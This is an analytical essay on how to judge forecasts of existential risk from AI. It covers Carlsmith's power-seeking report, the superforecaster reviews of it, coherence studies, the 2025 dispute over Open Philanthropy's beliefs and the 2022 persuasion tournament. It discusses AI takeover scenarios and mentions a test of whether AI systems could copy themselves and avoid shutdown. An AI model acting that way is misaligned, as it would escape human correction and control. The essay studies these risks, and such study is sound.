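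Soares could reply that Carlsmith's 40% itself commits the fallacy, since a world that has already failed four times will probably fail again. Carlsmith did try to account for this. He wrote that the chance of serious failures "goes up a lot" once one assumes the second and third premises, and that things look dire once the fourth has come true. It is hard to say whether he adjusted enough. When the two discussed what might link the steps, Carlsmith suggested very fast AI progress, general incompetence in government and industry, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. He doubted that the technical difficulty of alignment had much to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond. To prove the fallacy, a critic would need to name the linking factor, estimate how likely it is, and show that Carlsmith's later figures are too low to account for it.

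### Twelve invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy published reviews by twelve people, including Soares. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, described many of the claims as imprecise but asked for rough probabilities anyway. The reviewers' overall risk estimates ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%, a factor of nearly four million. Six reviewers gave estimates of 2% or below, and the other six gave estimates of 3.5% or above.

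The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest figure. He put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%, partly because he wanted more positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%, though his figures for the six premises multiply to only 44%. The multiple stage fallacy would produce this kind of gap, and Kokotajlo raised that worry himself. Some of the gap could also come from catastrophes outside the six premises.

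Reviewers sometimes reached similar totals despite large disagreements. One gave a 10% chance of powerful planning systems by 2070 and another gave 90%, yet both estimated the overall risk at about 2%. The second expected warnings and corrections to prevent serious damage. If such systems arrived in 2030, the first reviewer would have to raise their estimate a great deal, while the second would hardly have to change theirs.

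Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. His agreement shows that Carlsmith's inputs weren't unusual, but it can't rule out a bias in the six-premise structure, which Shah also used.

### Good Judgment's superforecasters

The reviewers knew the subject, but most had no public record as forecasters. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started a project to get reviews from superforecasters, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. It recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Open Philanthropy was paying outsiders to check its own employee's work, which is good practice by any of the procedural standards described earlier.

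The superforecasters, some of whom were also AI experts, first read the report and answered separately. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and where other superforecasters added forecasts. A final round followed in May 2023. These are the medians from that round, beside Carlsmith's and Soares's figures:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
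|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Permanent loss of power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | about 5% | above 77% | 1% |

The product of the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises is twice Carlsmith's, but for the last three it is about a fiftieth of his. They mostly accepted that companies would build dangerous systems, but expected people to bring those systems under control. They gave the fifth premise only 5%, so they were willing to use extreme probabilities.

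Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, assuming it arrived by then, a 6% chance that AGI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Most of the apparent conflicts between these answers and their others can be explained without concluding that the forecasters were inconsistent.

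The 80% estimate for powerful planning systems and the 40% estimate for AGI concern different events. A system could meet Carlsmith's definition by excelling at a few important tasks, so it may arrive well before AGI. The two estimates would be incoherent only if the one for AGI were higher. Carlsmith doubted that the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap, but that doubt concerns the estimates' plausibility, not their coherence.

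The 6% and the 1% are also probabilities of different events. Multiplying 6% by 40% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe by 2200. The 1% covers only catastrophes before 2070 that satisfy all six premises. The other 1.4 percentage points can come from catastrophes between 2070 and 2200, or from catastrophes of other kinds.

The gap between 1% and 0.2% is more suspicious because both figures are for the same event, but such a gap can arise even when every forecaster's estimates are coherent. The 0.2% comes from multiplying the medians for each step, and that product need not match anyone's opinion. Suppose three forecasters judge two steps. One gives 80% and 10%, another gives 10% and 80%, and the last gives 10% and 10%. Their products are 8%, 8% and 1%, so the median product is 8%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those gives 1%.

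Multiplying a group's median answers can also overstate its median overall estimate. Nine of the twelve invited reviewers gave a figure for every premise, and nearly all of their overall estimates match the product of their own figures. But multiplying the nine reviewers' medians for each premise gives 9.6%, while their median overall estimate is 3.5%.

The group's figures therefore don't show that any superforecaster was incoherent. Good Judgment did ask each of them whether a direct estimate would differ from the product of their probabilities for the premises, and in which direction. Anyone who gave 0.2% by one method and 1% by the other for the same event contradicted themselves, and the multiple stage fallacy is one possible reason.

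### Why Carlsmith hardly changed his mind

Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat toward the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he did not know how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. (The 2022 tournament tested their accuracy on AI questions.) He already knew that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. He also saw little reason to defer to forecasters on the sixth premise, which he regarded as largely a question of ethics.

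His point about already knowing has some merit, because expected news should change a person's estimate only a little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Carlsmith had put the risk at 10%, had thought it 80% likely that the panel's estimate would be lower than his, and would have moved to 14% if it wasn't lower. To be consistent, he should then move to 9% if it was. Carlsmith accepted the principle, writing that if higher figures from the panel would have raised his estimate, lower ones had to reduce it at least a little.

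His complaint about the written arguments is weaker, as he partly recognized. Most of the disagreement may be over how much weight each consideration deserves. Good forecasters may be better than other people at judging this without being able to explain their judgment in a review.

### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Coherence is an attractive test because critics can apply it before any outcome is known. There is also a mathematical reason to expect coherent forecasts to be more accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. The Brier scores for the two forecasts, where lower is better, will add up to 0.52 whichever outcome occurs. Giving 50% to each would score 0.50, so the coherent forecast is certain to do better. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is certain to score better, but the gain may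 be tiny, and the proof doesn't show that coherent people know more about the world.

Early studies of people found little connection between coherence and accuracy. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, cite one in which more expert doctors were more accurate but no more coherent, and another in which the correlation between the two was close to zero among professional economists. They suspected that such studies were too weak to detect the link, so they asked 268 people, from poker novices to experts, how often certain three-card combinations would turn up in 1,000 deals. Together, some of the questions covered every possible outcome, so a coherent person's answers to those would add up to 1,000.

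Perfectly accurate answers are automatically coherent, which can create a misleading correlation between coherence and accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared each person's coherence on one set of questions with their accuracy on another. Of the 30 comparisons in each group, the correlation was significantly positive in 25 for novices, 16 for amateurs and 27 for experts, and never significantly negative.

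Most events that forecasters care about don't have known probabilities, as poker hands do, but *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) found the same link in three forecasting tournaments. Scores on a questionnaire about the rules of probability predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait measured. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) found that superforecasters matched or beat other forecasters and undergraduates on tests of coherence. It also cites studies in which giving more weight to coherent people made a group's average forecast over 30% more accurate. Past accuracy is a better guide where it exists, according to *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021).

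Language models make larger tests possible because they will answer thousands of related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested models of that year against ten rules of probability. It measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's forecasts, then compared the violations with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. A positive correlation in the table below means less coherent models were less accurate.

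| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With a second measure of violations, the correlations for all ten rules together were 0.85 and 0.66. The rules for chains of conditional probabilities, which are at issue in the dispute over Carlsmith's premises, were among the best predictors. But Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models, and part of the correlation arises because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. A model that answers 50% to every question would also pass several of the checks. Adjusting a model's forecasts to obey particular rules made them more coherent on those rules but not reliably more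 accurate.

Newer systems rarely break the simple rules, so the forecasting company FutureSearch looked for forecasts that are logically compatible but absurd together. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an 8% chance that Russia invades some European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. The company had a language model find and repair such absurdities in nine AI agents' forecasts on questions from May and June 2026. Agents that needed less repair tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The repairs improved all nine agents' scores, though only four of the gains were statistically significant. This method measures more than coherence, because the model making the repairs has to judge what is absurd. An agent may need little repair because it agrees with that model.

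Carlsmith's doubt about 80% for powerful planning systems and 40% for AGI is the same type of objection as the one about Austria. A test of strict coherence can't settle the disagreement between him and Soares, because each one's premises are consistent with the rules of probability. All of these studies also used questions with known answers or ones that resolved fairly soon. The test is more useful for examining the superforecasters, whose individual answers are in a public spreadsheet. A critic could multiply the probabilities each person gave the premises, compare the product with that person's direct answer, and give less weight to anyone whose two figures are far apart. Forecasters who reached 1% by both methods would pass, as would those who reached 50% by both.

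## The 2025 dispute over what Open Philanthropy believed

Critics have held Open Philanthropy responsible for Cotra's and Carlsmith's figures, although neither report was an official statement of the foundation's views. Before calling an organization's estimate unreasonable, a critic has to show that the organization held it. In December 2025, several people who knew the foundation well argued publicly about whether it had held these estimates.

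The dispute began when Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked readers to check a claim he had been making in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers where they do the most good, had overestimated how long AI would take to arrive and underestimated the chance that it would ruin the world. His examples were Cotra's median of about thirty years and Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate. He also thought these views "were in control of funding" and that the foundation had promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

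Yudkowsky wanted evidence that people whose median AI timeline was under thirty years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial amounts of money, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind such views. The evidence had to date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because he thought ChatGPT had changed which opinions were respectable. He would not count internal discussion or forum posts by mid-level staff, since an organization can tolerate dissent that has no effect on what it does.

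For his own evidence, he said he remembered Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports were representative of its view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises. A recollection from years earlier is weak evidence, but it is relevant because a funder that tells applicants to address certain assumptions is treating those assumptions as its own.

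### What the replies conceded

The most informative replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* are on its LessWrong copy. One commenter mentions working at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and talking to the research group AI Impacts in 2019. Both details fit Rohin Shah, one of Carlsmith's early readers, whom AI Impacts interviewed for *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. The commenter, who said he knew somewhat more than was public, agreed that anyone who had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy in about 2020 would say a median timeline of roughly thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin.

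But he thought these beliefs had made little difference to grants for technical research. He argued that people almost always prefer to work on scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk because those are easier to influence. He also remembered a foundation staff member refusing to tell him what they believed, so that grantees would not adopt the funder's opinions. Yudkowsky remembered the staff being much more forthcoming, and both memories may be accurate.

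Another participant, named only as Buck in the discussion, is evidently the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He thought most of the foundation's AI safety spending had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's two figures. He said many of the staff held such views themselves, and that most of the people making grants because of AI risk had considered a takeover more likely than Carlsmith did.

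Shlegeris's documentary evidence was a statement by Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's AI work from 2016 to 2022. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%. He wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area even without that belief, but that the belief was important to prioritizing the cause "as highly as we're planning to". In a companion post, Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he described his views as fairly but not perfectly representative of the staff working on the subject.

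This statement answers only part of Yudkowsky's question. A chance above 10% by 2036 is compatible with a median of 2050, and Cotra's own figure for 2036 was about 15%. Karnofsky's words are good evidence that the possibility of early AI influenced the budget, but they don't show that anyone in charge rejected the thirty-year median. Shlegeris acknowledged that early scenarios could have guided the spending even if all the staff had thought them unlikely. He cited no document for his claim about the risk figures.

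Karnofsky evidently wrote one of the replies too, since its author describes overseeing the foundation's AI work in those years. He wrote that in November 2021 he gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036, and that he had already broadly held this view for several years. His median was therefore 39 years away, further off than Cotra's, which supports Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who dissented tended toward longer timelines. When he replied, Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 50% chance by about 2031. He accepted that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was, but said very few people had published equally specific forecasts that now look better.

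The evidence favors the foundation more on the risk figure. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. In 2025 he confirmed that this had been his view for most of the period. So one of the foundation's leaders had publicly rejected figures as low as Carlsmith's original 5%, though a range that starts at 10% does not amount to a warning that ruin is probable. Yudkowsky did not find the statement helpful, partly because "takeover" might include outcomes that are good for people.

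The foundation also published work pointing to shorter timelines, but slightly too late for Yudkowsky's test. Tom Davidson's report on how AI could speed up AI research came out two months after ChatGPT. In the LessWrong discussion, someone who had done much of the engineering for it said that the basic model had existed since December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release. Shah (if it was Shah) pointed out that two months is very little time for a slow organization to notice the change, revise its strategy and revive a suppressed report, as it would have had to do if it had been waiting until short timelines were respectable.

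### Eight private forecasts at Oxford

Yudkowsky had singled out effective altruists in Oxford for criticism. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, describing an exercise he had run in 2017 with well-known staff of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks to humanity. Each person drew a curve showing the probability that artificial general intelligence would exist by each date, without seeing anyone else's. Ord still had the curves, and their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

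The median of the eight dates is 2034, and it would stay there if any one person dropped out. The two latest dates raise the average to almost 2041. Six of the eight people expected AI before 2047, thirty years from 2017. These records contradict what Yudkowsky said about Oxford's timelines, at least for this group. They are also better evidence than memory. The philosopher William MacAskill, also at Oxford, recalled in the same discussion that Ord's median in 2017 was fifteen years, or 2032, but Ord's curve gives 2034.

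Eight people are a small sample, and Ord chose 2034 himself. The institute's founder, Nick Bostrom, did not take part, and its staff did not control Open Philanthropy's money. The year may also have been unusual. MacAskill remembered a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AI was five years away and DeepMind's game-playing systems had alarmed people. The exercise didn't cover risk, and Ord's published figure for existential catastrophe from AI was 10%, which is right at Yudkowsky's threshold.

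Ord thinks his 2017 dates have held up well, but the outcome is not yet known. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that his median for transformative AI was 2038. His 2017 dates also can't be compared directly with Cotra's 2050, because she was forecasting AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% or 30% a year. Matthew Barnett, another participant, still had a median of about 2045 for that event and considered 2050 reasonable.

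The exercise does show that outsiders could not have learned these people's beliefs from their published work. Some people kept short timelines private on purpose. One participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who wanted to take short timelines seriously but feared that saying so would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. If this was common, published forecasts underrepresented short timelines.

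People can cite their private views to answer a charge of poor judgment, but those views can't offset the influence of a published estimate, because nobody outside knew of them. Another participant suggested publishing a hash of a written forecast, which is a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal what the text says. The forecaster can release the text later, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A foundation could do this with its staff's forecasts every year at almost no cost.

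### Four ways to attribute a belief

The participants disagreed partly because they were using different kinds of evidence about what an organization believes.

| Evidence | What it indicates about Open Philanthropy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official statement | More than 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years (Karnofsky, 2016) | Covers one point on the curve and may be cautious for public reasons |
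| Commissioned report | A median of about 2050 (Cotra); a 5% risk, later above 10% (Carlsmith) | Leaders can use a report without adopting its figures |
| Distribution of staff views | Wide disagreement, with many reportedly above 10% risk | Counts people who decide nothing equally with those who decide |
| Belief implied by spending | Early AI was likely enough to be worth preparing for | Very different beliefs can justify the same grants |

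An organization's official statements are the fairest basis for a charge against it, because it chose to make them. Open Philanthropy made few that were precise enough to judge. Karnofsky's 2016 figure was only a lower bound on one probability, and he qualified his claim to speak for his colleagues.

How far a commissioned report counts against its sponsor depends on what the sponsor did with it. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* distinguishes Cotra's estimates of computation from an overall judgment about timelines. In his Cold Takes essay on the same report, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. So he relied on her framework without simply adopting her figures, and he can fairly be asked to defend the framework. Yudkowsky blamed the foundation more than Cotra because he held that responsibility lies mainly with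 whoever selects and rewards the people who produce an opinion. Under that principle, a disclaimer on the cover does little to protect the sponsor, but applying the principle would also discourage funders from publishing their employees' work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who disagreed with parts of both reports, told Yudkowsky that he had welcomed them as earnest attempts to open their reasoning to challenge.

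In an informal 2021 survey, four Open Philanthropy employees put the chance that misaligned AI would drastically reduce the value of the future at 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. Four volunteers can't represent the whole staff, but their answers show that some employees had high estimates before ChatGPT. Averaging the answers to 35% would produce an "Open Philanthropy estimate" that the person who answered 6% would reject. The average also wouldn't show whether anyone with a high estimate could approve a grant, which was Yudkowsky's question.

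### What spending can reveal

A funder may rationally make grants to prepare for a scenario it considers unlikely, just as people who expect their houses not to burn down buy fire insurance. Its grants therefore may not show which outcome it expects, even though they seem like the most reliable evidence because they cost money.

Suppose a funder has to choose between two grants of the same size. One helps only if transformative AI arrives within fifteen years, and the other helps only if it arrives later. The funder gives early arrival a probability of p. If AI does arrive early, the early grant does k times as much good as the late grant would do in its own scenario. The early grant is the better choice when

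p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + k).

The multiplier k could well be large, because if AI arrives late, other people will have years to do the same work. If k is 12, the early grant is better whenever p is above about 8%. Funders who put p at 10%, 50% or 90% would all choose it, so an outsider who saw the grant would learn only that p was above about 8%, and would need to know k to learn even that. Someone who assumed that k was 1 would wrongly conclude that the funder thought early arrival more likely than not.

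This is why the writer, who seems to be Shah, could accept Yudkowsky's description of the foundation's beliefs but deny that those beliefs mattered much for technical grants. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) similarly advises anyone planning under this much uncertainty to hedge against AI arriving early while also preparing for it to arrive late. Karnofsky compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy or sell a stock, and how to hedge, without working out a full probability distribution for its price. He said he had spent significant time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the foundation should do if AI were ten, five or three years away.

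A belief does affect spending when it is near the threshold for some grant, and the foundation had such grants to consider. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session held after her report, Cotra agreed that the difference between 2050 and 2032 was "a big deal" and would change Open Philanthropy's priorities. Karnofsky recalled that many people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. The foundation did not follow their advice, and he thinks following it would have been worse in many cases even if AI was close. His disagreement with them was therefore partly about what works, and readers can't distinguish that from a disagreement about dates by looking at a list of grants.

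Other motives also affect grants. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that, according to Open Philanthropy's write-up of a grant to MIRI, the organization considered any amount from $0.5 million to $1.5 million acceptable and chose the lowest because of the signal a larger grant would send. If so, the size of the grant reflected concern about appearances as well as any estimate of risk.

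A critic who wants to infer a funder's beliefs from its spending should look for grants that make sense under one estimate but not another. For example, it would be odd for a funder nearly certain that AI was five years away to pay for undergraduates to begin a decade of training, and a funder nearly certain that AI was fifty years away would have little reason to pay for an emergency plan now. Shlegeris said many of the foundation's decisions would not make sense if it had assumed that AI was more than thirty years off and the risk was below 10%. He is probably right, given how much Karnofsky's 2016 statement depended on AI arriving early, but nobody in the discussion checked the grants.

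### Whether acknowledging a 10% chance is enough

Yudkowsky had anticipated much of this defense. He wrote that conceding a 10% chance of AI by 2036 did not excuse the foundation and was an example of the harm he was complaining about. He asked readers to imagine a steamship that has hit an iceberg. One passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, and a few people are starting to listen. A man in a much more expensive suit then announces that, by his own expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week.

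After Shlegeris described how the foundation had prepared for early AI, Yudkowsky imagined the man in the suit adding that people must of course prepare for a faster sinking. Yudkowsky wrote that whether this excused the man depended on what would have happened without him, and that it wasn't clear the passengers would have been worse off. He thought ChatGPT, not Open Philanthropy, had finally made people pay attention. Shlegeris objected that the comparison was poor because the man in the suit would also have to be one of the main people acting on the possibility that the ship would sink sooner.

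Yudkowsky also argued that a funder who privately thinks disaster is unlikely will attract researchers who tell it what it wants to hear, so that even grants made "just in case" may do harm.

Yudkowsky had little direct evidence for this claim. He suggested that superforecasters might have given low estimates to please the foundation, but another participant replied that they had expected slower AI progress than its staff did, so forecasters trying to agree with their funder would have given higher estimates. Yudkowsky then proposed that the foundation secretly wanted critics to be more skeptical than it was. He pointed out that it had held a contest for challenges to its views on AI and given all the prizes to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. The contest took place in 2023, after ChatGPT, so by his own rule it doesn't count. His theory is also very hard to test if both agreeing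 and disagreeing with a funder count as flattery.

His complaint about publicity is stronger. Even the writer who thought the foundation's beliefs had little effect on technical grants said that some communities deferred to those beliefs a great deal. People who defer to an organization are likely to remember its median and forget the 10% chance of something much earlier. Open Philanthropy could have spent its money sensibly on early scenarios while other people concluded from the 2050 figure that they had decades to prepare.

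But the steamship story assumes the ship is sinking. If the evidence supports a 10% chance, the man in the suit is telling the passengers the truth, and they can decide whether 10% is enough to board the lifeboats. The story illustrates how much damage a respected but mistaken estimate could do, but Yudkowsky would still have to show, from the evidence available before ChatGPT, that the estimate was mistaken.

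## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

On October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and experts finished about four months of forecasting and debating threats to humanity. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Readers can compare an organization's estimate with that figure when judging whether it is too high or too low. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophes as "the gold standard", though not as necessarily correct.

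How much such a comparison proves depends on the participants' incentives and track record. Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, so the participants needed some other reason to answer carefully. Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have resolved, so those forecasts can now be scored.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A post by Rose Hadshar and the institute reverses these numbers, but its tables count 88 superforecasters on the AI questions.) About 30 of the experts answered as specialists in AI. The others worked on subjects such as nuclear weapons and pandemics.

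Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. In the third stage, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with a team of experts, and in the fourth, participants could revise their forecasts one last time. The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, so they offered prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

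### Paying forecasters to predict each other

For dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can resolve in time. The basic form divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster tries to match the other team's median answer, and the prize shrinks with the squared distance from it. If a forecaster expects the other team to be careful and unbiased, her best guess at its answer is her own best guess at the truth.

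Suppose the right figure for some disaster is 10%. If the members of the other team make different mistakes, some too high and some too low, their median may still come out at 10%. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, it may be 2%. The penalties for three possible answers are then as follows:

| Her answer | Other team's median is 10% | Other team's median is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, a careless guess | 0.1600 | 0.2304 |
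| 10%, the right figure | 0 | 0.0064 |
| 2%, the shared error | 0.0064 | 0 |

Both the Brier score and reciprocal scoring penalize careless guessing, which is the main attraction of reciprocal scoring. But when the other team shares an error, a forecaster who recognizes the error scores best by repeating it. If the right figure is 10% and the other team answers 2%, answering 2% adds 0.0064 to the expected penalty under the Brier score, while under reciprocal scoring answering 10% adds the same amount.

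Many forecasters also care about being right. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster's best answer is an average of what she believes and what she expects others to say, weighted by how much she cares about the truth and about the prize. If she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, believes the risk is 10%, and expects others to say 2%, she should answer (10 + 3 × 2)/4, or 4%. Karger and colleagues conclude that forecasters will report their honest best guess, but they reach this conclusion by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased.

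The paper illustrates some of these problems with an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if all three agree. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, because anyone who deviates loses the prize. If Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the serious modeling, they have to do it too. That addresses laziness, but careful people can still agree on a wrong answer.

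The paper also considers a forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language and ignores it because the other team won't have seen it. It proposes large teams as a remedy. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams are therefore less likely to overlook facts, but they do much less to correct an assumption that nearly all superforecasters, or nearly all AI safety researchers, share.

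Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group expected to be scored on the outcomes, a second expected reciprocal scoring, and a third expected no scoring. Their median errors, in that order, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, measured in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, where lower is better. Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring on this measure, but slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's whole range of estimates.

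Conditions were more favorable to the method in the test than in the tournament. In the test, people in the reciprocal group predicted the answers of superforecasters whom the researchers paid for accuracy about real outcomes, so the answers they were predicting were still tied to the facts. For AI risk in 2100, the tournament's superforecasters and experts predicted each other's answers, with no outcome to score either group against.

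Reciprocal scoring resembles the newspaper beauty contest to which John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market, where readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge the resemblance in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They call reciprocal scores a "silver-standard" measure and advise treating them warily until they prove useful for predicting real outcomes.

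In the tournament, participants gave their own forecast for each distant date and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Reciprocal scores depended on the predictions about other people, so participants who disagreed with everyone could say so without lowering their score. However, nobody was directly rewarded for the accuracy of their own long-range forecast.

### The estimates for 2100

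The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Hadshar reports these median estimates for AI, along with the medians of the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores:

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (30 and 29) | 12% | 3% |
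| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. For all causes combined, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. The median expert gave 20% and 6%.

The last two rows of the table show that in both groups, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts were less worried. Hadshar thinks this would be a reason to prefer the lower figures if reciprocal scores track accuracy about the distant future, but nobody knows whether they do. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small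 community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

Another, more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. If most participants believe the risk is low, those who share that belief will predict the median well without understanding AI any better. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, as we would expect if they assumed others shared their views.

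Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only a little of the gap between the two groups. Among participants who also answered a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts, a ratio of about nine. When the organizers later asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the figures rose to 1% and 6%, a ratio of six. Most of the dispute is therefore over what would happen once advanced AI exists, as it was between Carlsmith and the superforecasters who assessed his premises.

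### Four months of discussion

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they were offered money for persuading others.

Some participants thought there had been little real argument to persuade anyone. One commented on Astral Codex Ten that the organizers had apparently, and mistakenly, counted them as a superforecaster. They described the discussion as "barely above 'normal Internet person' level" and said that only about a third of their group had taken part. They also said that one member had maintained that humans could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. A biology expert wrote that on the AI questions they "just went with what everyone else was predicting".

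Comments on the institute's announcement describe similar problems. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply, by then no longer remembered the original reasoning well, and never got to know the team, which was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls and a chat server, and doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects in comment threads. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These dropout rates suggest that the complaints weren't unusual, though disappointed people may be more likely to write comments.

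Skeptics and concerned experts moved only slightly closer together in a later study with better conditions for reaching agreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They held video calls, and each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates said the arguments were not the reason.

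The participants then searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close the gap between the two sides by about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Both sides thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 (90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

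The 2025 paper on the tournament suggests confirmation bias as a reason for the stalemate. People who weigh evidence as Bayesian theory prescribes should move closer together when they share it, but those who look for confirmation of their existing views will not, and they risk less embarrassment when their forecasts won't be tested soon. As evidence, the paper notes that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years. This is suggestive, but someone who sincerely thinks AI will be safe until it is very capable would make the same pattern of forecasts.

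### The first 38 questions to resolve

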